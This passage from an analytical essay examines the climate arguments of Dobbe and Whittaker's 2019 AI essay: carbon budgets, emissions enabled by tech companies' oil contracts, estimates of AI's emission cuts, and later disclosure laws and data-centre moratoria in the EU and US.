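Dobbe and Whittaker's other premise, the carbon budget, is weaker as they state it. They write that the world is eight and a half years of current emissions away from "irreversible ecological collapse", citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, a little over eight years remained when the essay came out. The budget relates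 emissions to the chance of exceeding a temperature limit. The IPCC expects damage to grow with each fraction of a degree, including the loss of most coral reefs at 1.5 °C, but it does not identify 1.5 °C as the point of general collapse.

The essay also switches temperature targets. McGlade and Ekins's fractions are for 2 °C, and the IPCC's budget for a two-in-three chance of meeting that target would have lasted about 26 years from late 2019. Meeting it would still require rapid cuts, but 26 years is three times as long as the essay's deadline.

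### How much extra oil

Greenpeace estimated the emissions enabled by the Exxon deal. It used Microsoft's figure of 50,000 barrels a day, about 5% of what Exxon expected to produce in the Permian, and assumed the same mix of oil and gas as in 2019. Burning all this oil and gas would release an estimated 7.6 million tonnes of CO2e a year.

Extra oil lowers the world price slightly, so some other producers pump less while consumers burn more. Allowing for this, Greenpeace estimated that emissions from oil would rise by 3.4 million tonnes, about half of what burning the extra oil would emit. That was equal to 21% of Microsoft's own footprint, which does not include such emissions.

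Roussilhe and colleagues repeated the calculation with 15% downtime and got 6.7 million tonnes for 2025, without allowing for the market's response. Both calculations start from the same sales forecast, so their agreement is not independent evidence that Exxon produced the oil. It is also not obvious how much of the blame is Microsoft's, since Exxon drilled the wells and others burned the fuel. Nextjournal's *What's the carbon footprint of that oil and gas AI contract?* calls dividing the blame "very much a judgement call".

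Two former Microsoft employees, Holly and Will Alpine, founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign in 2024. Its *Hold Big Tech accountable for enabling the fossil fuel industry* makes a much larger claim, that the emissions from two Microsoft deals equal 334% of the company's 2023 footprint. Brapodd's *Burning Earth how AI helps Big Oil drill more* gives the underlying figures as 6.4 million tonnes a year from 50,000 barrels a day at Exxon and 51 million from 400,000 barrels a day at Chevron. The calculation multiplies barrels by emissions per barrel and attributes every barrel to Microsoft. Halving the total, as Greenpeace did for oil, would still leave more than Microsoft's own footprint, but only if Chevron's software actually delivered 400,000 barrels a day.

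With Nathan Geldner and the Purdue University economist Maksym Chepeliev, the Alpines then published a study of the whole industry in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. According to Inside Climate News, they fed forecasts of how much AI would raise productivity in fossil fuels and in renewable energy into a model of the world economy, with adoption ranging from none to heavy. In the model, annual emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes, or 1.2 to 4.8% of the energy sector's 2024 emissions.

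Holly Alpine told Axios in *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did not benefit fossil fuels. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four or five times as much as it improved oil and gas. The main reason is that fossil fuels supply far more energy than renewables, so an equal percentage gain has a bigger effect.

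This is the best attempt so far to answer the question Dobbe and Whittaker left open, but, as TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) points out, the results are modelled effects, not measured emissions. They depend on forecasts of what AI will do, which vary enormously. According to the news site DIGIT, the IEA expects AI to increase technically recoverable reserves by 5% and cut the cost of deepwater drilling by 10%. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie suggests that AI could help extract 470 billion to 1,000 billion more barrels from existing fields by 2050. The upper figure works out at 38 billion barrels a year, about as much as the world now produces. Roussilhe and colleagues call the resulting emissions "unrealistic, or even absurd".

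Reaching even the 2026 study's lowest estimate, 470 million tonnes, would take about 140 contracts with the effect that Greenpeace calculated for Exxon's. That is possible for a worldwide industry, but far more than anyone has documented. Comparing wells that use AI with similar wells that don't would provide better evidence.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby in the United States, told Axios that its members are producing more energy while reducing emissions. This may be true of their operations. But by the figures Greenpeace uses, a typical American barrel causes 0.51 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over its whole life, and 0.43 tonnes of that comes from burning it, so cleaner operations can remove at most about a sixth of the total.

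### If one supplier withdraws

If Microsoft cancelled its contract with Exxon, Exxon could go to Amazon or a specialist firm, or hire its own programmers. Roberts (2026) puts this serious objection to Holly Alpine and Chepeliev in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*. Imperial Oil, an Exxon subsidiary, agreed in 2019 to develop its own machine learning with a research institute in Alberta. Google withdrew from some of this work in 2020, but the industry still adopted AI faster in the years that followed.

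One reply is that substitutes are imperfect. Exxon presumably chose Microsoft because the alternatives were worse or cost more, so losing Microsoft would have some effect, though perhaps a small one. The campaign group Public Citizen makes a related point in *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, that technology companies sell oil producers specially designed tools as well as products that anyone can buy. Dobbe and Whittaker wanted a law binding all suppliers, which would also answer much of the objection, at least within one country. Another reply is that a company is morally responsible for what it helps to do even if someone else would have done it. That may be right, but it is not a reason to expect that less oil would be produced.

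Jeff Bezos defended Amazon's business with oil companies in 2019 by saying that "we need to help them instead of vilify them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech's eco-pledges aren't slowing its pursuit of Big Oil* (2019). This is a reasonable defence of software that finds leaks or plans wind farms, but it does not cover software for finding oil.

### AI that cuts emissions

Dobbe and Whittaker could draw on a good account of AI's benefits, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, which David Rolnick and 21 colleagues had published in June 2019. It surveys possible uses in 13 areas. Better forecasts of sun and wind, for example, let a grid operator keep fewer gas plants running in reserve. Machine learning can also help find materials for batteries, plan freight so that fewer lorries travel empty, and control heating in large buildings. Rolnick and colleagues did not add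 up the savings.

*Green and intelligent* (2025), by researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) and the consultancy Systemiq, examines how AI could cut emissions from power, food and road transport, which together cause nearly half of the world's emissions. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports that the reduction could be 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035, more than the increase from the power consumption of all AI. If that is right, the reduction would also exceed the upper figure in the Alpines' study, 1.8 billion tonnes.

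But the estimate assumes that governments and companies apply AI effectively in those sectors. The IEA's figure is smaller, at about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or 750 million after subtracting the emissions of AI's own infrastructure, according to Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*. Roussilhe and colleagues object that the IEA left out the emissions from extra oil and gas.

Some benefits are already measurable. Google used machine learning to cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. It also worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to build a model that finds leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, in satellite data. Batchu (2026) reports in *A new deep learning model maps global methane emissions from space* that the model detects 50% more plumes than human experts. Detecting leaks does not cut emissions until someone repairs them.

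In 2022, Lynn Kaack and colleagues, including Rolnick and Strubell, proposed a way to count all these effects together in *Nature Climate Change*. They include emissions from computing, the immediate effects of each application, such as balancing a grid or finding oil, and wider changes in the economy, such as rebound effects. Dobbe and Whittaker cover computing and one harmful application and warn about rebound effects, while most estimates of AI's benefits cover computing and the helpful applications.

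| What the estimate covers | Change in emissions (million tonnes a year) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon contract in 2025, after market response | +3.4 | Greenpeace |
| Exxon contract in 2025, no market response | +6.7 | Roussilhe and colleagues |
| AI in fossil fuels and renewables worldwide | +470 to +1,800 | Inside Climate News |
| AI across the economy by 2035, before its own emissions | −1,400 | Allianz |
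| AI in power, food and road transport by 2035 | −3,200 to −5,400 | LSE |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because they overlap and rest on different assumptions. None of them includes the effect of faster economic growth, which could be larger than some of the effects listed. MIT Sloan describes a simulation in which AI eventually makes the world economy 25% bigger and, without new climate policies, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6 °C.

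### What the companies did next

Google made the clearest concession in May 2020, as Greenpeace published its report on 14 partnerships between technology and oil companies. Google said it would not build custom AI "to facilitate upstream extraction", meaning finding and pumping oil and gas. The promise did not cover existing contracts, standard cloud services, or pipelines and refineries. That December, Google announced an agreement with Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, to offer cloud services in Saudi Arabia. In December 2026, Roberts still cites the 2020 statement as the source for Google's position, but outsiders can't check whether Google has kept its promise without seeing its contracts.

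Microsoft said in 2020 that it would not cancel oil contracts as part of its plan to become "carbon negative". In March 2022 it published principles under which it would do some custom work for energy companies only if they had net-zero targets. Such a target may cover only a company's own operations and leave out the fuel it sells, as Exxon's does. Microsoft told Inside Climate News in August 2026 that its approach "balances today's energy needs with the innovation required for tomorrow".

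Amazon's policy was to help energy companies speed up their renewable energy businesses, but Greenpeace found only one example of Amazon's technology doing so. Most of Amazon's oil contracts were for pipelines, shipping and storage, though it also hosted software that Shell tried out for planning wells in the Permian.

By spring 2020 all three companies had relabelled their oil and gas web pages as "energy". In July 2026 Microsoft's website again listed "Oil and gas" among the industries it serves, and AWS was still publishing case studies from oil companies in spring 2026. Among newer AI developers, OpenAI has a deal with Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, and the French company Mistral is developing models with TotalEnergies for exploration and oil reservoir engineering.

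## The policy recommendations and what governments have done since

Dobbe and Whittaker end their essay with seven recommendations. Governments have since partly met one of them, the call for disclosure, but none seems to have restricted the sale of AI to oil companies. The strongest measures governments have taken against AI's energy use are pauses on building data centres, which the essay did not recommend.

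### The seven recommendations

The first recommendation is that regulators require technology companies to publish their total energy use and carbon footprint, and to tell each customer how much of it comes from the computing that customer rents. Cloud services and programming tools would display the figure to developers as they work.

Companies would also have to account for what Dobbe and Whittaker call the "full-stack supply chain". They take the idea from *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), an essay and map by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler. Crawford and Joler traced an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from the mining of its metals through the labelling of its training data to its disposal. The map shows where harm occurs but does not total it, so a regulator would need another method to calculate emissions in tonnes of CO2e.

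Dobbe and Whittaker want governments to track total energy use, not just efficiency, because of the rebound effect. If a company halves the energy per query while the number of queries triples, its energy use still rises by half.

Dobbe and Whittaker also want governments to calculate the climate effects of AI whenever they adopt it in a field such as health or transport. They cite as evidence a 2016 paper by Cox and colleagues for the UK Energy Research Centre, which covered thirteen sectors outside energy. Cox and colleagues found only one British policy document on industry, business and innovation with a dedicated analysis of effects on the energy system. This suggests that ministries generally overlook energy, and they probably did so in AI policy too.

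Dobbe and Whittaker made a related proposal to combine technology regulation with green new deal policy, meaning large public programmes with both climate and social aims. They addressed it to Frans Timmermans and Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioners then preparing plans for climate and technology. Dobbe and Whittaker believed separate teams were handling the two subjects, but offered no evidence beyond their own impression.

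The recommendation on oil is the vaguest. Dobbe and Whittaker call for regulation "curbing the use of AI for fossil fuel extraction" but don't say what the regulation would forbid. It could ban only custom software for finding oil, which would affect a few contracts, or all cloud services for oil companies, which would also stop them from using AI to detect methane leaks.

The last recommendation is to halt surveillance technology that harms climate refugees. Dobbe and Whittaker argue that rich countries caused most of the warming and owe shelter to the people it displaces, yet Amazon, Palantir and others sell tools for tracking migrants at the American border. Their argument is about justice, and following the recommendation would not cut emissions. Their figure of 7 million displaced people is also weak support for their argument, because it comes from the Internal Displacement Monitoring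 Centre, which counts people who move within their own countries rather than across borders.

### The version in the 2019 report

Only two of the twelve recommendations in the AI Now Institute's 2019 report mention climate. Under the fifth, governments would require large AI providers to disclose the climate impact of AI development and to notify developers and researchers of the impact of their own computing. Companies would also have to report their emissions separately from offsets (the cuts or carbon removals they pay for elsewhere), a requirement that was not in the essay. A company that emitted 10 million tonnes and bought 9 million tonnes of offsets would have to report the full 10 million.

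In Recommendation 10, Crawford and colleagues would add climate, health and geographical displacement to algorithmic impact assessments, which usually cover bias and due process. An agency or company uses these assessments to examine the likely social effects of an AI system before deciding whether to use it. The addition gives officials a practical way to follow the essay's advice on policy outside energy.

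None of the twelve recommendations would limit the use of AI in fossil fuel extraction, even though the report repeats the criticism of oil contracts. The closest is number 7, which would give technology workers the right to know what they are building and to contest harmful uses of it.

### Whether measurement is easy

Dobbe and Whittaker write that "computing actual energy use is easy" and that companies can just as easily work out emissions per operation, training run, customer or facility. Some of these figures are much harder to calculate than others.

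A company can measure a facility's electricity use with a meter and estimate a training run's use by applying Strubell's method to its own records. In *Climate Change and AI*, a 2021 report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues agree that single runs are relatively straightforward to estimate.

A customer's share is harder to calculate because it depends on a rule for dividing what customers share. Suppose a server draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.4 when idle, and two customers each keep it busy for six hours a day. Each uses 6 kilowatt-hours directly, but the server uses another 4.8 during its twelve idle hours. Splitting that equally raises each customer's figure by 40%. Calculating carbon emissions also requires a rule on whether to count clean power bought on other grids.

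Dobbe and Whittaker also support a proposal by Roy Schwartz and colleagues to report the number of arithmetic operations a model needs. This count is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the hardware, but it cannot replace an energy figure, since energy use also depends on the hardware.

Dobbe and Whittaker are therefore right about a company's own totals but too optimistic about the finer figures, because a regulator would first have to set the rules for those. Outsiders are much worse placed to estimate these figures, as the 88-fold error over Google's architecture search showed. Clutton-Brock and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how often companies retrain and use their models, or how much of a data centre's load is AI. They recommend that operators report AI's share of the load, broken down into developing, training and running models.

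### What companies publish

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of CO2e. The energy figure includes cooling and idle machines, which many outside estimates leave out. Critics including Shaolei Ren, of the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google lowered its carbon figure to reflect its purchases of clean power and left the water used by power stations out of its water figure. At the average American emissions rate that Strubell used, the same electricity would cause about 0.1 grams of CO2e. Google also did not publish the number of prompts, so outsiders cannot calculate the total, and the median for text prompts is a poor guide to the energy used for video or long tasks.

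A month earlier, the French company Mistral had estimated the footprint of a roughly 300-word answer at 1.14 grams, 38 times Google's figure. The two companies used different models, grids and accounting rules, so the comparison hardly shows which service is cleaner. Such figures would be far more useful if companies calculated them the same way.

Most developers publish less than this. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of usage went to models with no published environmental data. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers, so the share may differ among the public, but there is no reason to think the developers of the most popular chatbots publish more.

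### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the disclosure that Dobbe and Whittaker wanted. Its Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*.

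The public does not see the result. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative who keeps the documents for ten years and gives them to regulators on request. The AI Act also protects the confidentiality of what regulators receive, including trade secrets. Both rules remain in the text as amended in July 2026, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

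The duty is also narrow. The Green Software Foundation notes that it covers energy but not carbon emissions or the manufacture of hardware. The foundation promotes its own way of measuring software's emissions, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but these gaps are real. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, finds that the Act also fails to address emissions from the uses of AI, which would include those from any extra oil it helps companies extract. It proposes interpreting the Act to cover the energy used to run models and to include environmental harm in the mandatory risk assessments. Including environmental harm would partly meet the 2019 report's tenth recommendation.

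Even the narrow duty may have an exception. The Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, excuses providers who lack energy data, according to a complaint by Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament. He argues that this violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The EU's ombudswoman then asked the Commission to explain the discrepancy (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). A developer that rents its computers could easily lack the data, because the cloud company has the meters. Dobbe and Whittaker made this complaint about Amazon in 2019.

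There is still no common method for measuring AI's energy use and emissions. At an online event covered by Euronews (2024), Commission officials said that once they had a method, they could put it into a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission was still consulting on how to take these measurements in April 2026, as Spencer Jones (2026) reported in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*. It is also considering an energy label for AI models, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Act gives it no legal basis for one.

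Since 2024, separate EU rules have required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity, water and renewable energy use each year. This meets Dobbe and Whittaker's demand for absolute totals. But the Commission's public database gives only combined figures, not figures for each site, and the reports do not separate AI from other computing. In March, the European Commission (2026) drafted a labelling scheme for data centres. The draft left blanks for the EU's total data-centre consumption, perhaps only because staff had yet to fill them in.

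The AI Act also addresses the surveillance of migrants by classing some border-control systems as high-risk, so their makers and users must meet extra requirements. These requirements are much weaker than the halt Dobbe and Whittaker wanted, and the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

TU Delft credits Dobbe's work with a part in the Act. But Greenpeace had asked companies for energy figures before 2019, so a similar demand in a later law is weak evidence of the essay's influence. The essay's influence on Clutton-Brock and colleagues is easier to trace, because they cite it when they recommend that governments require reporting of AI's emissions over its whole life cycle. Their recommendations were not binding.

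### American laws and moratoria

The United States has no federal law requiring AI companies to disclose their energy use. Congress did not pass Senator Ed Markey's 2024 bill for a voluntary reporting system. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 43 bills on data centres in the current Congress, 14 of them proposing new regulations, and none had become law by the end of July. The strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws and labour protections.

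States have done more. Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, found 47 state measures adopted in the 2026 sessions. Sixteen regulate data centres, nine cut back incentives for building them, and twelve involve collecting data or commissioning a study. Even these twelve may fall well short of the public accounts that Dobbe and Whittaker wanted, since a study can end with a single report to legislators. Much of the other activity concerns household electricity bills. For example, New Jersey's three laws of July 2026 include a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a campaign press release.

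New York has gone furthest. In June its legislature passed a bill that included a one-year halt on permits for large data centres, as French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it at once, and on 14 July she issued an executive order imposing a pause of up to a year. The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch (2026) in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. The bill would also set renewable energy goals for data centres, according to the campaign coalition NY Renews (2026) in *Gov Hochul*. Hochul had still not signed the bill on 2 December, when Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, covered a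 rally supporting it.

No other state has a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. Local pauses are much more common. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to impose one, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Dobbe and Whittaker asked governments to account for absolute energy use but did not ask for a cap. Moratoria on new data centres go further, because they stop efficient and wasteful projects alike. Whether they cut emissions depends on where developers build instead. Upstate New York gets most of its electricity from dams and nuclear plants, so a project that moved from there to a state that burns gas or coal would probably emit more. A pause also provides no information about data centres already running, unless the officials who study them publish their findings.

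### AI for oil extraction

No government appears to have restricted the sale or use of AI for oil and gas extraction. In 2021, Clutton-Brock and colleagues wrote that governments "may not wish to directly restrict" such uses, and asked governments instead not to pay for them. They also suggested that governments buy AI services only from companies with a net-zero target that includes emissions from their suppliers and customers. The effect on oil contracts would depend on whether the target counts emissions from the extra oil that AI helps a customer produce.

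There are practical reasons for the lack of action. A regulator would have to distinguish software that finds oil from software that prevents spills, and the same program may do both. A government that wants less oil produced can act more directly by refusing drilling licences, as Denmark did for new exploration in 2020. Refusing licences would not stop a country's companies from selling software to drillers abroad, but an export rule aimed at exploration tools might. Dobbe and Whittaker do not discuss either option.

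### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Clutton-Brock and colleagues support reporting requirements but concede that assessing an AI system's full effects is cumbersome and expensive, and that for many systems it would not be worth doing. The expense is a reasonable objection to studies of supply chains and enabled emissions, but much less so to publishing a large data centre's electricity use, because the operator already pays for that electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

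Companies also worry about trade secrets. A rival who knows how much energy a training run used, and on what type of chip, can estimate how much computation went into the model. A regulator could publish the energy figure after a delay, or release only yearly totals for each site, which reveal much less about any one model. The AI Act's blanket confidentiality protects these secrets but loses most of the benefit of disclosure, because customers and independent researchers cannot use the data.

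Disclosure could also affect competition, because a company that owns its data centres can measure its own energy use, while a start-up must ask a cloud provider that may also be its competitor. Dobbe and Whittaker proposed the fairest solution, which is to make cloud providers give each customer the figures for its own use.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that other policies would do more. A carbon price raises the cost of dirty electricity whether or not anyone knows AI's share of it, and also discourages people from burning the oil that AI helps to find. It would address both of the essay's concerns, which disclosure cannot do. But a carbon price works only where governments adopt it, and the United States has no national one. Clutton-Brock and colleagues also warn that companies can move computing across borders to avoid it. They want both carbon pricing and disclosure, and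 say that reporting works best alongside incentives to cut emissions. Requiring new data centres to supply their own clean power would also cut emissions directly, but regulators would need to know how much electricity each site uses to check compliance.

### AI Now's later demands

After 2019, AI Now widened its focus from energy to include water, supply chains and the people who live near data centres. In April 2023 it described technology companies' climate pledges as little more than marketing. It noted that Microsoft's emissions rose from 11.6 million tonnes in 2020 to 13 million in 2021, after the company had promised to become carbon negative. It also criticised spending on offsets and carbon removal as a poor substitute for cutting emissions. It reported a success in the Netherlands, where a campaign over water supplies led to a temporary ban on new data centres.

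By February 2025 the institute was asking for such limits itself. It and more than 100 other organisations signed *Within Bounds*, a joint statement by the Green Screen Coalition for an international AI summit in Paris. Another signatory was Climate Change AI, which promotes the use of machine learning against climate change. The signatories asked governments for "moratoria or caps" on the energy demand of data centres, and asked companies to power new ones with additional renewable energy produced locally. They still wanted disclosure, now for each data centre and both before and after construction, but added that reporting energy and water use is not enough unless the public has a say.

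The statement's signatories also revived a demand that the 2019 report had left out, that technology companies disclose their AI contracts with the oil and gas industry and end them immediately. Dobbe and Whittaker had asked lawmakers to impose such limits, while the demand in *Within Bounds* is addressed to the companies, which have refused similar requests from their own employees since 2019.
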